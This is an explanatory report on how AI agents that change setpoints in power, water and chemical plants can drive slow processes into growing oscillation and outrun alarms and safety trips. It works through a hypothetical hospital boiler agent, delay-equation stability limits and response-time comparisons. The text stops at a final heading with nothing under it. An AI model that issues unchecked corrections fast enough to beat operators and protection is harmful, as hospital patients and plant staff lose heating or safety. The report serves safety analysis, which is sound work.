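# Infrastructure accidents from AI agents that change control settings faster than protection can respond

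## How essential services are controlled and protected, and where an AI agent fits

Power stations, waterworks, gas networks and chemical plants run largely under automatic control. Computers compare instrument readings with targets and adjust valves, pumps and switches to bring the readings to those targets. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office computing. AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to decide on actions and carry them out, have begun to operate some of this equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes such agents reading process data, diagnosing faults and proposing new settings for building and industrial energy equipment.

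An AI agent with permission to change settings could cause an accident even if nobody attacks the system and no equipment fails. It could adjust a slow process, see no result, and keep adjusting until the process swings out of control, before the people or devices meant to stop it have acted. A heated water loop, like one that warms a hospital, can illustrate most of how this happens.

### The control loop

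A boiler heats water, a pump pushes it round the building, and the water comes back cooler. If the operators want the water to leave the boiler at 75 °C, that target is the setpoint. A sensor at the boiler outlet measures the actual temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint and works out a correction, and an actuator, here the burner's fuel valve, carries it out. The sensor then measures the new temperature and the cycle repeats, which makes this a feedback loop.

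The US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. One reason to automate them is that people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably. Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another. In the hospital, an outer loop might track the temperature at the far end of the pipework and adjust the boiler's setpoint accordingly. An AI agent would most naturally take over that outer loop.

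The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores the control program and runs it repeatedly. A supervisory system collects readings from many controllers, displays them to operators and sends new setpoints back to the controllers. When the equipment is spread over a region, as pumping stations are, the supervisory system is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one of NIST's examples, the control centre collects data from its field sites at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, so the readings on an operator's screen may be a minute old.

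Engineers commonly sort these systems into the levels of the Purdue model. Joint guidance from December 2025, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), uses those levels to show where AI is typically used.

| Level | Equipment | In the water loop | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, fuel valve, pump | Source of training data |
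| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The boiler's PLC | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operator screens | The boiler-house screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Records from every boiler on the site | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | Fuel purchasing, billing | Language models and agents that analyse data and improve workflows |

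Language models therefore mostly work at the top of the control hierarchy, often on data that has already left the plant. This is common practice, but nothing technical requires it. Joo and Kim's agents changed setpoints on a working air-handling plant that several research groups used every day. The plant was built from commercial equipment and run by a PLC.

### Dead time and gain

If the boiler runs hotter, the far end of the hospital will not start to get warmer for some minutes, because the water takes time to travel. The delay between changing a setting and seeing the first effect on the measurement is called dead time. Control Guru, a teaching site for process engineers, compares it to driving a car whose tyres respond two seconds after the steering wheel turns. In the site's simulated heat exchanger, a controller opened a cooling valve from 39% to 42%, and the outlet temperature stayed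 at 140 °C for 0.8 minutes before falling to about 138.4 °C.

Long pipes, heavily shielded sensors and the controller itself all cause dead time. Every controller measures, acts and then waits for its next cycle, so a loop's dead time can never be shorter than one cycle. An agent that takes thirty seconds to decide is acting on readings at least thirty seconds old.

Gain is the share of an observed error that a controller corrects at each step. If the water is 4 degrees too cold and the controller raises the setpoint by 4 degrees, the gain is one; if it raises the setpoint by 1 degree, the gain is a quarter. A higher gain makes a loop respond faster but oscillate more easily, according to the reference site Engineering ToolBox. Control Guru's tuning rule therefore lowers the gain as dead time grows. A modest gain doesn't prevent overcorrection if the controller takes many steps within one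 dead time, because each step corrects the same error again.

### The layers of protection

A plant's ordinary control system is the first of several layers of protection, and regulators expect it to fail now and then. If a control system does not meet safety-system standards, the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Control systems* allows a plant to claim no better than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years of continuous running.

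The next protection is an operator responding to alarms. When the water drifts past an alarm setting, the operator should notice, find the cause and act. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred.

If the operator does not act, the safety instrumented system should bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It must be independent of the controller, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, so that a single fault does not disable both. NIST notes that designers once kept the two systems physically separate, but some modern products combine them or let them communicate.

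A boiler has a simpler version of the same arrangement. National Board's *Operating Controls*, a guide for US boiler inspectors, describes two devices on a hot-water boiler. One cycles the burner to hold the working temperature, and the other, the high-limit control, stops the heat only if the first device fails. Some high-limit controls need a manual reset, so that an operator looks for the cause before restarting. The boiler code published by the Wisconsin Legislature requires a limit control that nobody can set above the boiler's marked maximum, so a command from an AI agent could not raise it past that point.

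Mechanical devices form the last layer of protection. Excess pressure inside a boiler pushes its relief valve open without any software or network connection. The boiler code forbids any shutoff valve between the boiler and its relief valve.

These layers protect a plant only while they are in service. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *Process Safety Beacon* describes an accident at a plant with several of them. Operators had the pressure control in manual mode and had bypassed the high-pressure interlock, and someone had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Staff had made a habit of bypassing safeguards to keep production going, and no AI was involved.

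How often protection fails also depends on how often it has to act. HSE classes a safety system as low-demand if it must act no more than once a year, and warns that control system failures that raise this rate also raise the overall chance that protection fails. A trip that fails once in every hundred demands would fail about once a century at one demand a year. If an agent drove the boiler to its limit every week without altering any protective device, and the odds per demand stayed the same, the trip would fail about once every two years.

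All the layers have limited time to act. Process safety time is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes its definition from the international standard IEC 61508 and adds that the safety instrumented system should be fast enough to prevent the harm even in the worst case. Specialists do not use the term consistently. In a January podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025), a member of the committee revising a related standard, IEC 61511, called it confusing and often misused. AI agents are likely to add to the confusion because the time is measured from the failure. When an agent issues a dozen permitted commands that together create a hazard, it is much harder to identify the failure than when a valve sticks.

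### Kinds of agent and kinds of access

Either a language-model agent or a learned controller can make the decisions. A language-model agent relies on a large language model and usually takes seconds or longer per decision. A learned controller is a control program trained by machine learning, often by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. It can decide in milliseconds, so it can drive a valve directly. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the established ways for AI to compute control actions.

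In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey research on language models in control and find them most useful as slow supervisors that adjust targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the process stable from one millisecond to the next. Engineers can often test a learned controller with standard stability analysis. That analysis is poorly suited to a language model, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and an error has no guaranteed maximum size. Du and Chan argue that stability guarantees weaken as the model controls the equipment more directly.

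A language-model agent is too slow to hold a pressure steady, but it can still cause trouble because many processes are far slower than it is. In Joo and Kim's plant, the chamber temperature takes about three hours (its time constant) to complete roughly two thirds of its response to a change in the supply-air setpoint. An agent free to act every ten seconds could send more than a thousand commands in that time. Joo and Kim prompted their agent every ten minutes and put a checking program between it and the plant.

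The damage either sort of program could do depends on its access. An agent that can only read the loop's temperatures cannot disturb the water. One that gives advice can disturb it only if an operator accepts the advice, which is a check as long as the operator examines each suggestion. An agent that can write setpoints acts on the process directly but leaves the PLC's program and the high-limit control unchanged. An agent with the widest access can change the control logic or the protection limits. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* envisages AI that revises control logic, with the affected programs validated again before use.

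HSE similarly distinguished remote diagnostic systems that only monitor a plant from those that can operate it and those that can change its software. It also told plant operators to consider whether a fault could cause such a system to operate outside its permitted mode. On the same page, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, HSE called direct process control by a learning system "novel" and asked for an adequate assessment of the risks.

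Software can enforce these boundaries. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent ran a thin-film coating machine with a digital key that limited what it could do, and an interlock that blocked an action from the operator's panel also blocked it from the agent. But the safety layer had no model of the coating process, so it could block forbidden commands without being able to assess whether permitted ones were sensible. The type of accident considered here consists mostly of permitted commands.

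### The accident, step by step

Suppose an agent is allowed to change the setpoint of a hospital's boiler and must keep the water at the far end of the building at 70 °C. The water loses 9 degrees on the way, so with the boiler at 75 °C it arrives at 66 °C. The agent should raise the setpoint by 4 degrees, once. But the water takes ten minutes to reach the far end, and the agent checks the temperature there every two minutes.

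At its first reading the agent raises the setpoint from 75 °C to 79 °C. Two minutes later the far sensor still shows 66 °C, because the warmer water has not arrived, and the agent adds another 4 degrees. It does the same at the fourth, sixth and eighth minutes, which brings the setpoint to 95 °C, 16 degrees too high. At the tenth minute the far end reaches the intended 70 °C, but only for one reading.

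The rest of the heat then reaches the far sensor, whose reading climbs over the next eight minutes through 74, 78 and 82 to 86 °C. The agent corrects the full error each time, and by the twentieth minute it has cut the setpoint to 39 °C while the far end is still too hot. The next swing will be towards cold, and it will be larger. A real boiler could not follow its setpoint this quickly, and an agent that allowed for its own earlier changes would have stopped at 79 °C. The example illustrates only what happens when an agent acts again because it has not yet seen an effect.

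If the boiler's marked maximum is 90 °C, the high-limit control cuts the fuel at about the sixth minute, when the setpoint reaches 91 °C and the far sensor's reading has not yet changed. This protects the boiler but leaves the hospital without heating until somebody resets the control by hand, which may be the more serious harm on a winter night. An operator who relies on the far sensor would notice too late to prevent the shutdown. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators are aware of them. If maintenance staff have left the high-limit control bypassed, only the relief valve still protects the boiler. Neither device reacts to water that is too cold.

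No known public report describes an accident that matches this sequence exactly. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because participants in a 2024 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found it unclear what counts as an AI incident in critical infrastructure and where operators should report one.

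## Control theory: why frequent corrections can destabilise a slow process

In the hospital example, the agent corrected the full error five times before the first correction reached the far sensor. According to control theory, whether such a loop settles or swings ever wider depends on how much of the error the agent corrects each time and how many readings pass before a correction shows.

### The delay equation

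Let x(n) be the error at the agent's nth reading, in degrees above or below the target. After each reading the agent changes the setting by enough to remove a fraction K of that error, where K is the gain. The number d counts the later readings that still show no effect. The error then follows this equation:

x(n+1) = x(n) − K·x(n−d)

The next error is the current error minus the correction the agent chose d readings ago. At the hospital, K was 1, and d was 4 because four readings passed before the first correction showed.

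To test whether the loop is stable, mathematicians look for solutions in which the error changes by the same factor, λ, at every step. Putting x(n) = λⁿ into the equation gives:

λ^(d+1) − λ^d + K = 0

Some of the solutions are complex numbers, which represent swings, and the size of each solution is the growth or decay per step. The error dies away only if every solution is smaller than one. When K is just above zero, all of them are. As K rises, one pair eventually reaches a size of exactly one, and the swing then neither grows nor shrinks. The loop is therefore stable if and only if:

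0 < K < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))

*A note on difference-delay equations* (Levin and May, 1976) published this limit in a journal of population biology. *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) extended it to two linked quantities. The limit falls quickly as d rises, from 2 when d is 0 to 1 when d is 1, 0.35 when d is 4 and 0.24 when d is 6. The hospital agent's gain of 1 was almost three times the limit for its delay.

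### The same process at two speeds

Suppose a process has a dead time of 60 seconds, and a reading taken exactly 60 seconds after a change misses the effect. An agent corrects half of the error each time, so K is 0.5. If it acts once a minute, one reading misses the effect, so d is 1 and the limit on K is 1. If it acts every ten seconds, six readings miss the effect, so d is 6 and the limit is about 0.24. In both cases the temperature starts 4 degrees above the target.

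| Time (seconds) | Error when acting every 60 seconds | Error when acting every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 120 | 2 | −8 |
| 180 | 0 | −5 |
| 240 | −1 | 24 |
| 300 | −1 | 2.75 |
| 360 | −0.5 | −65 |

The slower agent overshoots by one degree and settles. The faster one orders seven cuts of 2 degrees, 14 degrees in all, before the first cut shows up in the temperature at 70 seconds. The temperature falls to 11 degrees below the target at 140 seconds, climbs to 27 degrees above it at 260 seconds and drops to 66 degrees below it at 370 seconds. Solving for λ gives growth of about 8.5% per step, so the swing doubles roughly every 85 seconds, and a full cycle takes about 220 seconds. The reading at 300 seconds is nearly correct only because the temperature is passing the target on its way down.

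The process, the dead time and the gain are the same in both columns. A plant could move from the first column to the second by replacing a language model that takes a minute per decision with one that takes ten seconds, without anyone changing a control setting.

An agent can act often without destabilising the process if each correction is small enough. One that acted every ten seconds but corrected only a twelfth of the error each time would apply the same total correction per minute as the slower agent, and it would settle because a twelfth is well below 0.24. Stability depends on how much correction the agent orders within one dead time. For the process to settle, the fractions ordered in that time can add up to no more than 1 when d is 1 and about 1.45 when d is 6. This limit never exceeds about 1.57, however often the agent acts. The faster agent in the table went over it by ordering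 corrections that totalled 3 times the error.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats the process as a pure delay, after which each change appears at full size. Real temperatures respond gradually, so the first readings that show a change understate it, and an agent is likely to keep correcting for longer than it would with a pure delay.

The equation also lets the swing grow without limit, so it is a better guide to whether a swing will start than to how large it will become. In a plant, the swing stops growing when a valve reaches the end of its travel, a setpoint reaches the edge of its permitted range, or a protective device trips. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a regulator that punishes a population of agents after a delay, and its swings also stay bounded once the delay passes its critical value. A bounded swing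 can still be large enough to shut a plant down.

Assuming a fixed gain is another simplification. A language model's answers vary, so it can make several corrections in a row that are too large even if its average gain is safe.

### Several agents at once

If two agents read the same sensor and each corrects half of the error, the process receives the whole correction. The once-a-minute loop then has a gain of exactly 1, which is its stability limit, and the temperature keeps swinging 4 degrees either way. A third agent would make the swing grow. Each agent is stable alone, so examining one would not reveal the fault.

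*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of political institutions. Many individuals respond to one broadcast signal, such as the gap between actual and expected inflation. Pooling their responses filters out individual mistakes, but it also raises the loop gain, and beyond a critical number of people the system diverges. Holding elections less often makes it stable again. Although the model is about politics, it suggests that adding agents to a plant's control loop to improve accuracy can make the loop less stable if all of them can act.

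Two agents can also disturb each other while controlling different quantities. Suppose one controls temperature and the other controls pressure. Each temperature correction raises the pressure reading, and each pressure correction lowers the temperature reading. Matsunaga's formula covers the symmetrical case. If each side effect is a little over half as large as the intended effect, the limit on the combined strength of the corrections falls by about a third, from 0.24 to 0.16 when d is 6.

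Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, produced a conflict between two agents on a working 5G mobile network with simulated radio links. One agent enlarged the share of capacity reserved for urgent traffic whenever messages arrived late. The other cut the total capacity whenever part of it lay idle, to save energy. The second agent treated the first one's safety margin as idle capacity, and its cuts made messages late again. The swings in capacity appeared only when both agents ran. Throughput starvation in the other class of traffic reached 40 to 55%, then fell to 0.3% after the researchers added a program that vetted each change and enforced a minimum wait.

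Their proof describes the same mechanism as the delay equation. An agent keeps stepping in one direction until its own latest change becomes visible, so it overshoots by at least its step size times the number of decisions it makes in the meantime. The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof, because when the load rose a second time, the capacity limit moved again in only three of five runs. The researchers gave both agents simple fixed rules so that any instability had to come from the interaction between them and not from a sophisticated AI.

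Power-grid software already has to handle overlapping commands. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes a design in which every application, including language-model agents, sends its setpoints to one program that determines the final values. This prevents contradictory commands, but two agents whose commands agree can still overcorrect together.

### An outer loop that moves too fast

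An agent in the outer loop must work more slowly than the inner-loop controller it supervises. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) recommends that the outer loop's time constant (the time to complete about two thirds of a response) be at least four times the inner loop's, and preferably ten times. At a ratio of three or less, the loops begin to counteract each other and resonate.

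The figure of four comes from a short calculation. Suppose both loops respond in the simplest way, with time constants τ₁ for the outer loop and τ₂ for the inner one. Their combined behaviour depends on the solutions of:

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

Here s has the same role as λ in the delay equation. The solutions are free of oscillation only if τ₁ is at least four times τ₂. The inner loop also completes 98% of its response in four time constants, so nearly the full effect of one outer-loop change appears before the next.

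If the boiler's loop has a time constant of five minutes, the agent's loop should have a time constant of at least 20 minutes, and preferably 50. In this idealised calculation, the swings caused by a faster agent still die away, and even two equally fast loops overshoot by only about 16%. Real processes have less margin for error. Skogestad points out that the inner loop's time constant acts as extra delay for the outer loop, on top of any dead time in the pipes. The gap between the loops' speeds can also shrink without anyone retuning them. If a worn burner responds more weakly to the controller, the inner loop slows down, and an agent that was slow enough last year may now be too fast.

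### Switching between sound controllers

An agent with wider access might choose among several controllers, such as one for cold mornings and one for mild weather. Testing each one separately is not enough. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching between stable systems can make the whole unstable, but that it stays stable if the switches are far enough apart in time.

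Frequent switching between controllers can destabilise a process because even a stable controller may let one quantity grow for a while as it brings another down. If the agent switches controllers during that growth, the next one starts from a worse position. If a series of switches is badly timed, one period of growth can follow another with no recovery between them.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this mathematics to an AI agent that does the switching. In their analysis, the loop is certain to be stable if the average time between switches is longer than:

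ln ν / (γ − βτ)

Each controller shrinks a measure of the error at a rate of at least γ, and switching controllers can multiply that measure by up to ν. The total delay, τ, includes the time the AI spends reasoning and calling other software, and each second of it lowers the guaranteed rate by β. In the paper's simulated system, γ was 0.609 per second and ν was 2.2. Without delay, the agent had to wait an average of about 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulation lost stability close to that value. With the paper's value of 2.5 for β, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required wait to 2.2 seconds. At a delay of about 0.24 seconds, stability is no longer guaranteed, however long the agent waits.

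An agent can therefore destabilise a plant by always picking the controller that currently looks best, if this makes it switch too often. Retuning the controllers uses up the same margin. In one simulation by Eslami and Yu, with slow retuning, a short delay and four seconds between switches, the system settled. In another, with fast retuning, a longer delay and 0.4 seconds between switches, it diverged. Their stability condition is conservative, so a system that violates it will not necessarily diverge. They also acknowledge that the condition's constants may be hard to establish for a language model.

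### A language model as an unreliable network

Language models introduce additional faults, which Du and Chan match to faults that engineers know from control over communication networks. The time a model takes to answer acts as a delay. A failed call acts as a lost message, which leaves the previous setting in force. A hallucination, meaning a plausible but wrong answer, acts as a disturbance because the wrong setting reaches the plant. Even a lost message can do harm at a bad moment. If the hospital agent's calls had started to fail after the eighth minute, the boiler's setpoint would have stayed at 95 °C.

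Du and Chan write the model's chosen settings as:

θ = θ* + δ

The ideal settings are θ*, and δ is the model's error. The stability condition has two parts. First, the underlying loop must be input-to-state stable at θ*, meaning that a limited disturbance can push the process only a limited distance off course. Second, δ must stay within a known bound, at least with high probability. If both hold, the process stays within a band around its target, which widens as the error bound or the time between calls to the model increases.

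Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to supply its own assumptions. The second part of their condition is harder to meet. A language model can be confident and wrong, so its stated confidence does not measure its error rate, and Du and Chan find no existing method that provides the uniform bound the condition needs.

The template suits occasional mistakes better than overcorrection, because it needs a limit on the model's error that holds whatever state the plant is in. The hospital agent's setpoints moved further from the ideal as the swing grew, so only a cap on the setpoint could have bounded its error. The template also covers only the harm from waiting too long between calls, as old settings become outdated. The delay equation covers the harm from acting too soon, so a suitable interval has to satisfy both.

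A model's response time sets a minimum wait between corrections, but this protects only processes whose dead time is shorter than that wait. Experiments can also hide the model's delay. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a simulation of two heaters paused for 30 seconds at a time while the model decided.

### Whether an agent can allow for the delay

The agent in the delay equation responds only to its latest reading, but a language model could also account for the delay. It could learn from the plant's manual that water takes ten minutes to arrive, and wait that long before correcting again. It could also keep acting but subtract the corrections already on their way. If it did this perfectly, d would drop out of the equation, the predicted error would be multiplied by 1 − K at each step, and any gain K between 0 and 2 would be stable. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability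 in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* offers some support for the idea that using more than the latest reading helps. In its simulations, quick reactions to stale signals caused swings, and agents that learned from their whole history of punishments resisted them.

Engineers have long used the subtraction method, known as the Smith predictor, but it needs an accurate estimate of the dead time. Skogestad warns that an aggressively tuned Smith predictor can be extremely sensitive to errors in that estimate, and that even a delay shorter than expected can make it unstable. He finds a conventional controller better unless the delay is known very accurately.

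Suppose the ten-second agent corrects the whole predicted error and estimates the dead time at 60 seconds when it is actually 70. Its first correction is right, but when the effect does not appear on time, it orders the same correction again. After five minutes the error is 8 degrees, twice what it was at the start, and the swings keep growing. With a gain of 0.5, the same mistake would do no lasting harm. In a water loop, the delay changes whenever the pump changes speed, so an agent would need to keep updating its estimate and keep its gain low enough for the loop to stay stable when the estimate is wrong.

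The controller would also need to count every correction that has not yet taken effect, which people do badly. In the beer game, an experiment on supply chains, players order stock that arrives after a delay. They tend to order too much because they overlook part of what they have already ordered. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that language-model agents make the same error.

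An agent may know about a delay and still overcorrect. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test of language-model agents in a simulated supply chain, the agents' written reasoning mentioned incoming shipments, yet they still ordered in bursts. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times under a standard ordering rule. Supply chains differ from boilers, but in both, a controller that ignores the delayed effects of its earlier actions can overcorrect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that agents' decisions can vary from run to run even when demand and stock are identical, so an agent that waited correctly in a test might not wait in service.

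An agent can subtract only the corrections it has a record of. An operator who opens a valve by hand, or a second agent on the same pipe, also makes changes whose effects have yet to arrive. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's two agents had no way to learn of each other's actions. Eslami and Yu similarly conclude that no single agent can in general check whether their stability condition holds if different agents set the switching rate, the retuning rate and the delays.

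## Timing analysis: which protective layers an agent can outrun

An agent outruns a protective layer when the process becomes dangerous before that layer has acted. This depends on how quickly the process can become dangerous as well as how quickly the agent decides. An agent that decides in three seconds could not outrun even a human operator if the tank it controls takes a day to overheat.

### The timing condition

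Any protection, human or automatic, works only if:

detection time + decision time + action time < time remaining before harm

The times on the left should be the slowest credible ones. According to *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for a safety controller, engineers must always assume the maximum response time, which must be shorter than the process safety time. Action time lasts until the process responds, so if a trip closes a fuel valve at the start of a long pipe, the action time includes the pipe's dead time.

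The time on the right needs a starting point. Process safety time normally starts at the failure. The refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides it at the trip point, the reading at which the safety system should act, because only the time after that point is available for the trip. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) uses "process safety time" for this later part alone, because nobody may be able to tell when the failure began. This definition suits AI agents better because it does not depend on which command was the mistake.

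Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the available time with a division:

time remaining = (value at harm − value at alarm) ÷ rate of change

Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column in a chemical plant. The column normally ran at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, its trip point was 0.9 bar and its design limit was 5.3 bar. They simulated a closed valve at the top of the column and measured how long the pressure took to rise from the trip point to the design limit. In this and two other scenarios, the time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for an operator's response to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in those cases. Some processes can therefore reach their limits before an operator can respond, even without an AI agent.

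The division assumes a steady rise, but a growing swing speeds up. If the error doubles at regular intervals, the formula becomes:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(harmful error ÷ error at alarm)

### The half-time margin

A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Dearden explains the other half as an allowance for ageing. Deposits can make a valve stick or a sensor respond more slowly, and worn seals can slow a valve even in a clean fluid. A trip that uses half the available time when new will still act in time after ten years if its response slows by 7% a year.

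Dearden considers the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and the time between overhauls. A level sensor that cuts the power to a pump motor is unlikely to slow down, so it needs less margin than a valve in a dirty fluid. He also finds a slowdown of 7% a year "disconcertingly high" and would question the design of any trip that slowed that fast.

The margin allows for slow equipment, but an agent could use it up by making the process move faster than the designers assumed. Suppose an agent increases a boiler's fuel while reducing its water flow, and the temperature rises twice as fast as in the designers' worst case. The temperature would then take half as long to get from the trip point to the level that causes harm. Even a new trip would act only just in time, and one that had slowed with age would act too late.

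This requires an unusual combination of commands more than a high rate of them. Akintoye and Harrow's scenarios already included valves that closed completely, so an agent with access to only one of those valves could hardly cause a worse outcome than the simulated one, however often it moved the valve.

### How long operators need

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains when a plant may count an operator's response as a layer of protection. The operator must finish within a maximum allowable response time, which should usually be no more than half the process safety time. The paper calls for this limit to be longer than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and longer than ten if the work involves going out into the plant.

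Detection takes moments if an alarm sounds, but can take four hours if it depends on an operator's inspection round. Bridges and colleagues assume the decision takes five minutes in a simple process with a clear alarm and a troubleshooting guide, and 10 minutes in a complex one. The 10-minute figure comes from older research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40.

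Operators can be quicker in practice. Three companies ran 98 drills covering 12 alarm responses, with average times between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes. Every operator finished within the 10 to 30 minutes allowed. But each drill began when a supervisor handed the operator a card, so the drills did not test whether anyone would notice the alarm.

An upset caused by an AI agent would probably be harder to handle. Under the method of Bridges and colleagues, a response gets no credit if the operator must diagnose a novel fault, and a run of plausible but harmful commands may well be novel to the people on shift. A response also needs closer checking if the operator gets no feedback that an action is working, and in a process with a long dead time, that feedback comes late. Time pressure also makes errors more likely. The method multiplies operators' error rate by ten if they have only about two thirds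 of the time they normally need.

Coordination between several people takes even longer. pv magazine reports that manual switching of key voltage equipment slowed the response in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

### Response times compared

Relays are among the fastest protective layers on an electricity grid. A relay detects a dangerous condition and signals a circuit breaker to open. In underfrequency load shedding, relays disconnect some customers when generation falls short of demand and the grid's frequency drops. NPCC, which sets reliability rules for the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, requires these relays to wait a minimum time before they act (NPCC, 2012). SERC, its counterpart in the south-eastern United States, also sets a minimum, and its rules provide for some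 slower relays that stop the frequency from settling below normal after a disturbance.

Automatic voltage control works over longer periods. *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability* (Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues, 2020) puts most power system controllers at 1 to 10 Hz, which should include automatic voltage regulators. Tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage in steps, act after a much longer delay to avoid responding to brief fluctuations. ABB's manual for a unit that controls them, *Bay control REC670* (2017), includes curves for the delay before the first command.

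Learned controllers are faster than all of these. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, timed small neural networks on the control computers of DIII-D, a US fusion experiment. The network's own calculation often takes only a small part of each control cycle. For one pressure controller, it takes 0.8 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle, and measurement and actuation take the rest. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) describes a controller that steadied a particle beam, making each decision in a few microseconds. It kept learning during operation, and *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) cites this as direct evidence that such control is feasible on current hardware. Both are research machines, so these results indicate what the technology can do more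 than what utilities use.

Language models are much slower. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) tested an agent that schedules computing tasks for autonomous vehicles. The 27 calls to a model took an average of 3.0 seconds each, and the slowest few took more than 4 seconds.

An agent often needs several model calls to make one decision. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents recover a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor from faults. Each call took two to three seconds, but the whole recovery took far longer because the software also retrieved plant data, simulated each proposal and sometimes prompted the model again. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how old an observation is when the action based on it takes effect. This age includes communication and queuing delays, which a model's response time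 leaves out.

| Function | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, one decision | 3.6 microseconds to 2.7 milliseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Underfrequency relay | At least 0.1 seconds (0.2 in Québec), plus the breaker's opening time; some relays wait 1 second or longer | NPCC, SERC |
| Automatic voltage regulation | About 0.1 to 1 second per cycle | Hatziargyriou and colleagues |
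| Language model, one call | 0.2 seconds to several seconds | *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* |
| Safety instrumented system | Depends on the process; up to half the process safety time | Dearden |
| Language-model agents, complete fault recovery | 33 to 52 seconds on average | Vyas and colleagues |
| Tap changer, first command | 30 to 180 seconds | ABB |
| Alarm and operator response | Allowance of more than 5 minutes in the control room or 10 in the plant; 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms in stricter guidance | Bridges and colleagues, Akintoye and Harrow |
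| Control-room diagnosis, before any coordination | 10 minutes for a 90% chance of being right, 40 for 99% | Bridges and colleagues |

### A worked example

The agent that acted every ten seconds in the control-theory example caused a swing that doubled about every 85 seconds. Suppose a similar swing starts at 0.5 °C and does harm at 16 °C. It has to double five times, which takes about seven minutes. An alarm at 4 °C sounds after three doublings and leaves two more, or just under three minutes. The steady-rate formula would have given about six minutes.

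An operator who needs ten minutes is far too late. Even one who matched the fastest average in the drills, 2.2 minutes, would have less than 40 seconds left for the correction to take effect, which is shorter than the 60-second dead time in this example.

Halving the alarm limit gives the operator only 85 more seconds. To give the operator ten minutes, the alarm would have to sound at about 0.12 °C, and ordinary fluctuations would probably set it off all day. The alarm could also mislead the operator. A full temperature swing takes about 220 seconds, so the alarm might sound for a minute, clear as the temperature passed the target, and sound again for the opposite error shortly before the harm.

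An automatic trip has a much better chance. Suppose it acts when the error reaches 8 °C, 85 seconds before the harm, and shuts off the heat within ten seconds. If the shutoff takes effect immediately, the error reaches only about 8.7 °C. If it takes another 60 seconds to have an effect, the error grows to about 14 °C. The trip still prevents the harm, but it uses 70 of the 85 seconds available, which breaks the half-time rule. Setting the trip at 4 °C would satisfy the rule, because 70 seconds is less than half of the 170 seconds then available.

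An operator is more likely to respond in time when the process is slower. With the same alarm and harm limits, a ten-minute response is fast enough if the swing takes more than five minutes to double. A process like Joo and Kim's test chamber, whose temperature responds over hours, would probably leave an operator plenty of time.

### What an agent can outrun

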